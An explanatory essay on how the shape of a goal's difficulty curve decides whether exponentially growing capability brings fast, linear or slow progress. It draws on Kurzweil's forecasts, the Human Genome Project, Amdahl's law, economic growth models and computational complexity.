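# When exponential growth in capability brings fast progress, and when only linear progress: how the difficulty of a goal limits growth-rate arguments

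## What does it mean that exponential growth can bring only linear progress?

Many forecasts about technology rely on a growth-rate argument, which is an inference from the growth rate of an input to when or how fast people will reach a goal. The forecaster notes that computing power, research effort or the ability of AI systems doubles every so many months, and infers that people will soon reach some goal. For example, in *Expect exponential progress*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in April 2008, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that a dollar would buy a billion times more computation within 25 years, and that this growth would "unlock a solution to global warming".

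How much progress exponential growth in capability brings depends on how fast the work rises as the goal gets closer. If the goal takes a fixed amount of work, exponentially growing capability can finish it quickly, with most of the work done near the end. If each step takes twice as much work as the last, each doubling of capability adds only one step, so progress is linear.

### The basic terms

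Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Someone who saves $10 a week has $10 after the first week, then $20, $30 and $40. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period. If the savings doubled each week instead, they would go from $10 to $20, $40 and $80. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. A town that grows from 100 people to 200 in three years, and to 400 in three more, has a doubling time of three years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

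Exponential growth can be slow. Money at 1% interest grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* points out that using "exponential" to mean "fast" causes confusion. When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether trends in computing were exponential, Kurzweil answered as though Tuomi had denied that computers had improved much at all, which Tuomi's view did not imply.

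The remaining terms concern work, and can be illustrated by digging a shaft into ground that gets harder with depth. Input productivity is how much useful work gets done per unit of time. A crew of four, for example, does four digger-hours of work in an hour. The level is how far progress has got on a stated scale, here the depth in metres. The difficulty curve is the total work needed to reach each level. If the first metre takes 10 digger-hours, the second 20 and the third 40, the totals are 10, 30 and 70. A lone digger would spend 10 hours on the first metre and 40 on the third. But if the crew starts with one digger and doubles after every metre, each metre takes 10 hours, so the shaft deepens linearly while the crew grows exponentially.

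### A genome and a lock

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a fifteen-year schedule for reading the three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. Kurzweil (2007) used it in a talk to illustrate exponential growth. In 1989 researchers had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome. Seven and a half years into the schedule they had 1%, and sceptics felt vindicated. At a constant rate, the project would have taken about 750 years. But if the total doubles every year, it grows from 1% to 100% in about 6.6 doublings, or less than seven years. Growing from one ten-thousandth to 1% also takes about 6.6 doublings, so the project was about halfway done at 1%, measured in doublings.

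Kurzweil has the pace about right and the dates somewhat wrong. In September 1998, roughly halfway through the project's schedule, the US National Human Genome Research Institute reported in *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) that public databases held 180 million bases of human DNA, or 6% of the genome. At one doubling a year, the total would have reached 1% in early 1996. Kurzweil's own accounts also differ, since the Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised an earlier talk in which he placed the sceptics' objection at year 10. After 1998, though, growth was close to what he describes. Researchers had finished 1.75 billion bases by October 2001, according to *Meeting Highlights*, a conference report (Wixon, 2001). That is 3.3 doublings in three years, or one every 11 months, and Kurzweil gives 11 to 13 months as typical of such trends. The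 project announced completion in April 2003, two years early.

The smooth curve doesn't show how much the pace of sequencing depended on people's decisions. NHGRI noted in 1998 that large-scale sequencing of human DNA had "begun only recently", because the first five-year plan had dealt mainly with maps of the genome. The low total at the midpoint therefore partly reflects the order of the project's work. Resources also affected the pace. According to *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, the project moved slowly until competition from a private company, Celera, prompted a large increase in resources. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports a similar explanation from Bob Waterston, who directed one of the main sequencing centres. After a "disappointing 10 percent" by 1998 (a higher count than NHGRI's), the centres had to scale up greatly.

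A rough calculation separates the effect of better machines from that of higher spending. In 1998 the project could sequence about 90 million bases a year at around 50 cents each. For November 2002, Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists a capacity above 1,400 million bases a year at under 9 cents each. Capacity rose more than fifteenfold, while the price per base fell between five- and sixfold. Running at full capacity would have cost about $45 million a year at the start and about $125 million at the end, so the growth in capacity took nearly three times the spending as well as better machines. Someone who extrapolated only the improvement in technology would have expected the project to finish later.

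The project also aimed to sequence only the euchromatic regions, which make up about 90% of the genome, as *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* explains. The rest is highly repetitive and much harder to sequence. Within the euchromatic regions, the billionth base took about as much work as the millionth, which is why doublings of capacity turned so directly into progress. If the goal had been to sequence every base, the last 10% would have taken far more than 10% of the work.

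A combination lock with one binary digit (0 or 1) has two possible combinations, and each further digit doubles the number. Suppose a machine can try about a million combinations in a year, enough to search a 20-digit lock completely, and its speed doubles every year. It can search a 21-digit lock the next year and a 22-digit lock the year after. The table compares this with an idealised genome project that starts at 1% complete and doubles its total every year.

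| Year | Speed, relative to the start | Share of the genome read | Longest lock searched within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 20 digits |
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 21 digits |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 22 digits |
| 3 | 8 | 8% | 23 digits |
| 4 | 16 | 16% | 24 digits |
| 5 | 32 | 32% | 25 digits |
| 6 | 64 | 64% | 26 digits |
| 7 | 128 | finished | 27 digits |

The input is the same in both cases. One project goes from almost nothing to done, and the other gains seven digits.

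Linear progress of this kind is still a real achievement, because without exponential growth the pace would slow sharply. A machine stuck at its original speed would need 1,024 years to search a 30-digit lock, while the improving machine can do it within year 10. Any particular lock is also a job of fixed size, so someone who wants to open one 40-digit lock can reason as Kurzweil does about the genome and correctly expect to wait twenty years. This reasoning no longer applies when the goal is open-ended (ever longer locks) or when nobody knows how many digits the lock has.

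### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out the most ambitious growth-rate argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). People use the best tools of one generation to make the next, so the rate of progress itself rises. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short statements by scientists and writers, he gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, and later engineers designed new ones on computer workstations. Success also attracts money, which speeds growth further. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but a new one replaces it. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines across the twentieth century, and found that growth had continued from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Growth had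 also sped up, with speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

He concluded from this that most people forecast badly because they assume the current pace of progress will continue. He expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, along with the "Singularity", his term for technological change so rapid that it breaks the continuity of human history.

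The argument is hard to dismiss because it holds up even if its estimates are far off. Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy as much computing around 2023. If computing doubles every year, an estimate of the brain's capacity that is a hundred times too low delays the date by less than seven years, and one that is a thousand times too low delays it by about ten. By this reasoning, most disputes about the size of a goal hardly matter, as long as the growth continues and the goal has a definite size.

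Being able to tolerate a hundredfold error in the estimated work helps a lot when the work is uncertain by about that much. It helps very little with the lock, where each additional digit doubles the work and the number of digits is uncertain. A forecaster who mistakes a 60-digit lock for a 30-digit one underestimates the work by a factor of a billion and predicts the date thirty years too early, and this mistake is easy to make about a lock nobody has examined.

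Kurzweil's model includes a difficulty curve, though he does not use the term. He assumes that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge of how to build computers, and that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount to that knowledge, however much people already know, so discovery never gets harder. He calls the first assumption conservative because the gains from different innovations multiply. A better circuit, better wiring and a better processor design each raise a chip's power by some factor. That is a fair point about chips, and his 49 machines support it. But it does not show how much effort the next innovation will take to find, and the record of computing hardware is no evidence about other kinds of goals.

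Kurzweil accepts part of this, writing that sufficient hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expects the software to come from brain scanning, which he also expects to improve exponentially. The biologist PZ Myers attacked that step. When Kurzweil complained that he had allowed two decades for reverse-engineering the brain, not one, Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the timescale made no difference, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any date except exponential growth. Myers has the stronger argument. The genome forecast worked because researchers knew there were about three billion bases to read. Kurzweil could count the brain's connections, but that count doesn't measure the work needed to understand what they do.

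### Claasen's law

In 1999 Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that usefulness is the logarithm of technology. A base-two logarithm counts doublings, so the logarithm of 8 is 3 because doubling 1 three times gives 8. Under Claasen's law, going from 1 gigabyte of memory to 2 adds as much usefulness as going from 16 to 32. If the technology doubles at regular intervals, usefulness rises in a straight line.

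The puzzle behind the law is why people cope so easily with exponential change. Claasen (1999), in *High speed*, a conference paper on chip design, asked what the average consumer would gain from endless increases in computing power, and whether the pace would be overwhelming. Elektor's magazine article *How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?* gives the logarithmic answer that people perceive equal multiples as equal steps. A horse cart covers thirty kilometres in a day, an early car in an hour and a supersonic aeroplane in a minute. Transport took centuries to become roughly a thousand times faster, while information technology improved by as much in ten to fifteen years without bewildering anybody.

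Classen's law is an observation about experience. Nobody in the exchange measured usefulness, and people disagree about simple cases. A standard illustration is that a modern Ford Mondeo is not much better than a Model T at getting its passengers from one place to another. When the technologist Chris Swan praised the law in *Classen's law* (2009), a reader objected that the Mondeo was significantly more useful because how people travel also matters. Swan conceded that it does.

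Swan went further and stopped believing in the Singularity because of the law. A true singularity would need usefulness to grow exponentially. If usefulness grows only in proportion to the number of doublings, the number of doublings per year would have to grow exponentially, which is called double exponential growth. Swan thought this unlikely because engineers were already struggling to keep chips improving at the old rate.

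Kurzweil believed he had found double exponential growth in his 49 machines, so the two positions are closer than they look. If Claasen is right about usefulness and Kurzweil is right about computing, people got one step of usefulness every three years in the 1930s and one every year around 2000. Progress therefore sped up by a factor of three over most of a century, which is faster than linear but far from a rupture in history. To get a rupture, Kurzweil needs either a much sharper rise in the growth rate, such as the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good imagined would occur when machines design their own successors, or a measure of usefulness that rises faster with computing power than Claasen's does.

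### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: how fast the input grows, how fast the level rises, and how much the level matters. Kurzweil often presents an answer to the first as an answer to the second, as when he moves from computing speed to global warming. Claasen goes straight from the first to the third, without separately measuring what the technology can do.

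The genome project shows that the amount of work completed and its value can differ even on a job of fixed size. Its planners proposed to finish one-third of the sequence by 2001, concentrating on regions known to contain genes or other features important to biologists. That third would be worth more than a third of the full result, so progress counted in bases would understate what biologists had gained.

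Kurzweil gives an example that counts against Claasen. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 nodes to 80,000 in two years, and the public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and everybody noticed. Both are two doublings, so they are equal on a logarithmic scale, but the second added a thousand times as many machines. The number of people on a network plainly matters, as well as the number of doublings. In the lock example, the change in value can be even more abrupt. The machine gains exactly one digit each year, but if the only lock with anything behind it has 25 digits, the first four gains are worth nothing to the machine's owner and the fifth is worth the whole contents of the vault.

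## How does the shape of difficulty set the speed of progress?

The genome project and the lock-searching machine had the same growing input and differed only in their difficulty curves. A short calculation gives the pace of progress for any difficulty curve.

### From productivity to level

Suppose input productivity starts at P₀ units of work a year and grows at a constant rate g:

P(t) = P₀ · e^(gt)

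The number e is about 2.718, and using it means that growth compounds continuously instead of once a year. The doubling time is 0.693/g, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 (e to the power 0.693 is 2). An input that doubles every year therefore has g = 0.693. Adding up productivity from time 0 to time t gives the total work done:

W(t) = (P₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

After a few doublings the −1 makes almost no difference, so total work grows at the same rate as productivity. Real inputs often behave like this. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, and found that cumulative production rose roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) showed that cumulative production is also steadier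 than yearly production, since good and bad years partly cancel.

The level at time t is the x that solves

D(x) = W(t)

The speed of progress at any moment is productivity, P(t), divided by D′(x), the work that the next unit of progress takes. Progress is linear when this work rises exactly as fast as productivity, as it did for the shaft and its doubling crew.

The table gives the equation's solution for six difficulty curves. The last three columns show the level for an input that starts at 1 unit a year and doubles every year, with k = 2 and a = 1.

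| Total work D(x) | Level in the long run | Pace | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, e.g. 1,000 units | Complete | Ends at a definite date | Done (year 9.4) | – | – |
| ln x | e^W(t) | Faster than exponential | A 641-digit number | A 657,000-digit number | A number with 689 billion digits |
| x^k | Proportional to e^(gt/k) | Exponential, with a doubling time k times longer | 38 | 1,230 | 1.26 million |
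| e^(ax) | About (g/a)t | Linear | 7.3 | 14.2 | 28.1 |
| e^(x²) | About √(gt) | Square root of time | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| e^(e^x) | About ln(gt) | Logarithm of time | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Each row comes from solving D(x) = W for x. If D(x) = x^k, then x = W^(1/k), so doubling x takes k doublings of W. If D(x) = e^(ax), then x = ln(W)/a, and the logarithm turns the exponential growth in W into a straight line with slope g/a. In the e^(x²) row, reaching twice the level takes four times as long. In the last row, each doubling of elapsed time adds only about 0.7 to the level, so the level appears to barely move over any ordinary planning period.

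These results depend on the scale used for x. If someone counts doublings of x instead of x itself, the x² row becomes 5.3, 10.3 and 20.3, which lie on a straight line. The same progress can be called "linear" or "exponential", so these words mean little until the speaker names the scale.

### Where the shapes come from

Computing problems provide examples of most of these curves, but searching for something rare can produce all of them except the fixed job. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) treats research as drawing numbers at random and keeping the highest. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, whatever distribution the numbers come from. Finding a value above x therefore takes about 1/p draws, where p is the probability that a single draw exceeds x. If one draw in a million is good enough, the search takes about a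 million draws.

The difficulty curve therefore depends on how quickly draws become rarer as their quality rises. Under a Pareto distribution, which describes wealth and city sizes, very large values are rare but not extremely rare. The work then rises as a power of x, and an exponentially growing number of draws gives exponential progress. If the tail falls off exponentially, so that each extra unit of quality cuts the odds by the same factor, Jones gets linear progress, a result he credits to the economist Samuel Kortum. The normal distribution gives the square-root row. A sample of a thousand people should contain about one who is at least 3.1 standard deviations taller than average. A sample of a million should contain about one at 4.8 or more, and a billion one at 6.0 or more, so each thousandfold increase in sample size adds less height than the one before. The Gompertz distribution,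 which demographers use for life expectancy, gives the logarithmic row.

The ln x row requires a log-Pareto distribution, which has so many huge values that even a constant number of draws per year can produce exponential growth. Jones uses it to illustrate the method and doesn't think it is realistic, partly because it implies far more inequality in firm size than exists.

Jones treats ideas as recipes and measures work by the number of ingredients available. If each ingredient is either in or out, 30 ingredients make about a billion recipes and 31 make two billion. Suppose that researchers who add one ingredient learn the worth of every new recipe that contains it. This is a generous assumption, since the first ingredient adds one recipe to judge and the thirty-first adds a billion. With an exponential tail, the best recipe then improves by the same amount with each added ingredient. Each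 such improvement takes exponentially more recipes but only one more ingredient, so exponential growth in ingredients gives exponential progress. Jones supports his model by pointing out that patents and publications have multiplied. It predicts a growing flow of useful ideas, whereas Kortum's predicts a constant one. Whichever model is right, a forecaster has to express D in units of the input that is actually growing, because a D measured in recipes can't be combined directly with a growth rate measured in ingredients.

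Manufacturing offers the best-documented cases of power-law returns. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. Sahal later pointed out that, under this rule, costs must fall exponentially over time if production grows exponentially. Nagy and colleagues found that this held closely for their 62 technologies. They also found that forecasts from Wright's rule were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone. When production has risen along with time for decades, it is hard to infer a difficulty curve from such data, because costs might have fallen even without the additional work.

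The exponent can also change. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, studied 4,405 rocket launches between 1960 and 2025 and estimated that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload. At that rate, cumulative payload has to double 2.9 times before a dollar lifts twice as much, so k is about 2.9. But the cost fell only 17% per doubling during the Cold War (a k of 3.7) and roughly 44% afterwards (a k of 1.2). A forecaster in 1989 who predicted future payloads perfectly but used the exponent from the previous three decades would have expected the cost to fall at about a third of the pace it did.

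### Why a fixed goal suits a growth-rate argument

For a goal of fixed size, setting W(T) equal to D and solving for T gives the finishing date:

T = (1/g) · ln(1 + gD/P₀)

The amount of work appears only inside a logarithm. The table gives the years needed for three jobs when productivity starts at 1 unit a year.

| Work | No growth | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
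| 1,000 units | 1,000 | 16.9 | 9.4 |
| 1,000,000 units | 1,000,000 | 36.8 | 19.4 |
| 1,000,000,000 units | 1,000,000,000 | 56.7 | 29.4 |

If capability doubles every year, a job a thousand times larger takes only ten more years. This is why Kurzweil's predicted dates could be roughly right even if his estimate of the brain's computing power was far off.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 note by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, reaches the same logarithm from a practical question. A researcher with a long calculation can afford one computer, and must decide whether to buy it now or wait, given that the speed a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months. A job that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes earliest if it starts today. For a longer job, it is best to wait and buy a machine that can do it in 26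 months. A job that would take 41 months today, for example, finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year. By the note's formula, a calculation that needs a thousand years on the current machine can be finished in 15.4 years, including the wait, and one that needs a million years in 30.4. Someone who could upgrade continuously would save at most another 26 months, however large the job.

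Errors in D change the predicted date much less than errors in g. For the million-unit job, doubling the work delays completion by one year, while halving the growth rate delays it by more than 17. The growth also has to last. With yearly doubling, half of all the work happens in the final year, so a forecast made at the start relies almost entirely on machines that nobody has built yet. If productivity stopped growing after year 10 and stayed at 1,024 units a year, the job would take 985 years instead of 19.4. So if the size of the job is at least roughly known, a dispute about a fixed goal should mostly be about how long the trend will continue.

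### One-off gains and faster growth

Suppose somebody finds a way to do the same work a thousand times faster. Under exponential difficulty, the level after the first few doublings is approximately

x(t) = (g/a)t + (1/a) · ln(P₀/g)

The starting productivity P₀ appears only in the second term, which doesn't change with time. Multiplying P₀ by a thousand raises the whole line by 6.9/a without changing its slope. A higher g makes the line steeper.

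The lock-searching machine, which could search 20 digits in its first year and gained one digit a year, could be improved in two ways. One version is a thousand times faster from the start but still doubles its speed every year, so it starts at 30 digits and gains one a year. The other starts at the original speed but doubles it every six months, so it starts at 20 digits and gains two a year. The first version is ahead for ten years, but after thirty years the second is 20 digits ahead, and the gap keeps widening. A comparison in year 1 would show 31 digits against 22, which could easily mislead someone about which machine will be better in the long run.

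The same thousandfold gain helps more when difficulty rises more slowly. With D(x) = x², it multiplies the level by about 32 at every later date, so the absolute lead grows every year. For a large fixed job with yearly doubling, it brings the finish forward by ten years. One-off gains can also add up to a growth rate if they keep arriving. Much of the long rise in computing speed came from separate inventions that each helped once. When a new method gives a large jump, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether it adds to the usual stream of improvements or is part of that stream.

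### Goals made of several parts

So far the growing input has done all the work. Most real goals include something that it doesn't speed up, which is a bottleneck.

Take a job that takes one unit of time, of which a share s cannot go any faster. If the rest goes N times faster, the new time is s + (1 − s)/N, and the overall speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/s, a limit known as Amdahl's law. In the standard example, used in Saylor Academy's teaching material, 95% of a program can run in parallel on many processors. If the whole program takes 20 hours on one processor, the other 5% takes one hour, so no number of processors can make the program more than 20 times faster. Running the parallel part 10 times faster makes the whole program 6.9 times faster, running it 100 times faster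 makes the program 16.8 times faster, and running it 1,000 times faster makes the program 19.6 times faster. If the speed of the parallel part doubles every year, the program gets halfway to its ceiling in a little over four years, and further doublings after year 10 add almost nothing to the speed-up.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) made the original argument without equations. About 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs were for "data management housekeeping", which had to run in sequence, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. Even if engineers halved the share or did slightly better, throughput could rise only five- to sevenfold. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. He also thought it was hard to foresee how engineers would overcome a given bottleneck, because they would already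 have removed an easy one, but noted that they had overcome every one so far.

Two decades later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. In three physics programs the sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of about 200 at best. Gustafson's team got speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021 by making the problems bigger. Scientists who get a faster machine usually run a finer simulation in the same time, and the sequential part (loading the program, for example) barely grows with the size of the problem. Amdahl's ceiling still applies to the original small problem, but it matters only to someone who wants that particular job done sooner. People who want more of what the fast part produces can keep gaining, provided the slow part doesn't grow along with it.

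A bottleneck can also produce linear progress by itself. If each improved crop variety needs a full growing season before breeders can start on the next, they get one generation a season even if computers make every other step instantaneous. On a chart, this looks the same as exponential difficulty. Faster growth in the input would distinguish the two, because it makes the line steeper only under exponential difficulty.

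Economists use a more general version for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the outputs of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is above 1, tasks can replace each other, as brick and timber can in a wall, and enough growth in one of them raises output without limit. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. At σ = ½ the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, which is Amdahl's law again, with each fraction as the time a task takes. When σ is close to zero, total output roughly equals the smallest of the parts, just as a carmaker with a million engines but only four wheels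 can finish only one car.

The slowest-improving part eventually sets the pace because the faster parts come to take almost no time. Suppose two tasks start out equal with σ = ½, and one doubles in speed every year while the other speeds up by 1% a year. After ten years, total output has risen 2.2-fold, and nearly all the remaining time goes to the slow task. From then on, output grows at about 1% a year, although half of the original work is still doubling in speed every year.

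Computing is a real example of capability growing much faster than productivity. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's comparison of a present-day desk computer with the best machines of the early 1970s. Computing power rose by a factor of about 100 million, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive", and the US economy kept growing at around 2% a year. Jones gives part of the reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

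Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines kept improving at their historical rates, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. By this estimate, better machines raised productivity mainly by spreading to new tasks. The figure is uncertain because it relies on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated in which years, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

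The same arithmetic makes forecasts very sensitive to the last few bottlenecks. In a job of 20 equal tasks, making 19 instantaneous speeds up the job 20 times, and making the last one instantaneous too removes any limit on the speed-up. Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios for AI are therefore far apart. If automation continues along broad historical lines, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, the last weak links disappear and growth in the model accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast scenario is too slow. It forecasts growth of at least 30% in 2040, compared with 13% in that scenario, mainly on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Data on computing speed cannot settle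 this disagreement, which depends on when machines take over the tasks that people still do.

### Is exponential growth the right default?

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress, a project on the history of technology, thinks forecasters should start from exponential growth and treat anything slower as needing an explanation. He gives a historical argument and a theoretical one in *Exponential growth is the baseline*. The historical argument is that transistor counts, battery energy density, clock accuracy and much else have improved exponentially for long periods. Like Kurzweil, Crawford expects new technologies to take over as old ones level off. The theoretical argument is that an economy grows exponentially if it invests a constant share of its output at a constant return. For example, if it invests 10% of its output each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested,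 it grows 3% a year.

The assumption about difficulty is in the words "constant return". An economy of size 100 invests 10 and gains 3. At size 200 it invests 20, and if the return is still 30% it gains 6, which is again 3%. But if the return has halved by then, it gains only 3, and should the return keep halving with every doubling of the economy, growth is linear. Constant returns amount to D(x) = x, and halving returns to D(x) = x². An input that grew exponentially for reasons of its own would still give exponential progress with x². Here the input grows only as fast as the output that pays for it, so the same curve gives a straight line. (Capability that feeds on itself more strongly than this behaves differently again.)

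Crawford accepts the finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up a constant growth rate has taken exponentially more researchers. He answers that a growing economy can afford them, because reinvesting a fixed percentage gives an exponentially growing research budget, which offsets the falling productivity of each researcher. That is correct for one particular rate of decline. With constant returns, the percentage growth that each researcher contributes halves whenever the economy doubles, and doubling the number of researchers exactly makes up for it. If their contribution falls faster than that, reinvestment alone doesn't keep growth exponential. Crawford also concedes that exponentially more researchers eventually requires an exponentially growing population, and that the world's population may level off at around eleven billion by 2100.

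Crawford's argument is stronger against people who expect faster-than-exponential growth. Scott Alexander describes their intuition on his blog, Slate Star Codex, using transistors: a new material that makes them 5% smaller gives the same percentage gain whether a chip previously held a hundred or a million. If every discovery works this way, difficulty follows the ln x row, and a growing number of researchers should bring faster-than-exponential progress. Crawford repeats Alexander's calculation that if American economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be 50% a year and the average income would be $50 million.

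The strongest evidence against an exponential default comes from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that capital and labour don't explain. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, then extended both to 2019. Actual TFP stayed close to the line and fell well short of the curve. It rose each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level, so its growth rate fell from 2.5% to about 1% as the total grew. The straight-line model also did better in most of the 23 countries studied, and the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger. Measured research effort rose over the same decades, so linear TFP growth is roughly what exponential difficulty would produce.

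A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, which concerned an earlier version of the argument, questioned the statistics and pointed to a reanalysis. In it, exponential models did better on long-run data, and the linear model's advantage in recent data came mostly from how the two models treated random errors. The 2026 paper still pairs the linear model with errors of constant size and the exponential model with errors proportional to TFP, so some of the linear model's advantage may have the same source. The result of the forecast from 1983 is harder to explain by the treatment of errors, because the exponential curve itself ended up too high.

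In The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, Crawford replied to that earlier version. He found the twentieth-century evidence compelling but pointed out that a single straight line does not fit longer periods. Philippon had dealt with this by letting the slope jump around 1650, 1830 and 1933, as major new technologies arrived. Crawford objected that nothing in the model explains why the jumps should get larger or closer together, as they must if growth over the very long run is faster than exponential. For forecasts of a decade or two, the line still has the better record. A forecast over a century has to allow for another jump, and neither Crawford nor Philippon can predict its timing or size.

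## Which computing problems grow hard slowly, and which quickly?

Computer scientists can often derive a difficulty curve by counting the steps a method needs for a problem of size n, while economists have to infer theirs from a few decades of noisy data. Here n might be the length of a list to sort or the number of digits in a number. The step count, called the running time, is a difficulty curve with the size of the problem as the level.

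A running time is polynomial if it rises no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if each added item multiplies it by a fixed factor, as each extra digit did with the lock. The difference affects how much a faster computer helps. Suppose an old machine can handle at most 100 items in an hour for each running time below. The table shows how many items a faster machine could handle in the same hour.

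| Running time | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| n | 100,000 | 100 million |
| n log n | 43,000 | 27 million |
| n² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 | 120 |
| n! | 101 | 102 |

Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook *Computers and Intractability* made this kind of comparison famous. If computing speed doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years. That lets a computer solve a quadratic (n²) problem about 32 times as large in the same time, but it adds only ten items to a problem whose work doubles with each item. In the last row, n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, so going from 100 items to 101 multiplies the work by 101.

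### Polynomial problems, and one that looks like them

The number of steps needed to compute π to n digits grows almost linearly with n. The usual methods take roughly n(log n)³ steps, most of them spent multiplying enormous numbers. If a machine can produce a million digits in a given time, one that is 1,000 times faster can produce about 350 million, compared with a billion if growth were exactly linear. Fast multiplication relies on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Since the 1960s, the standard method for computing the transform has taken about N log N steps for N data points. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports an OpenAI proof that the transform requires close to N√(log N) steps, at least for methods that only add and scale numbers. The number of steps these methods need will therefore always grow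 slightly faster than linearly.

Aaronson also reports a proof that multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n^2.25 steps and that no method can improve on that exponent. The schoolbook method takes n³ steps, so a machine 1,000 times faster lets it handle matrices with 10 times as many rows. The best possible method could handle about 22 times as many. For most problems, people know only how long the best method so far takes, and someone may yet find a faster one.

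The determinant and the permanent of a matrix have almost the same definition but apparently very different curves. To compute either, pick one number from each row without using any column twice, and multiply the numbers together. Do this for every possible choice σ and add up the products:

det(A) = Σ sgn(σ) · a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n)

perm(A) = Σ a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n)

The determinant differs from the permanent only in the factor sgn(σ), which is +1 for half of the choices and −1 for the rest. For the 3 × 3 matrix that contains the digits 1 to 9 in order, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450 (Gil, 2026, *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*).

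Both sums have n! terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, because the extra products cancel. Repeating this can turn every number below the diagonal into zero, and the determinant is then the product of the numbers on the diagonal. This takes about n³ steps, so a laptop can compute the determinant of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix in about a second. The permanent adds all its terms, so the extra products don't cancel, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, or 10³⁰ for a 100 × 100 matrix. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and the same shortcut works for both.

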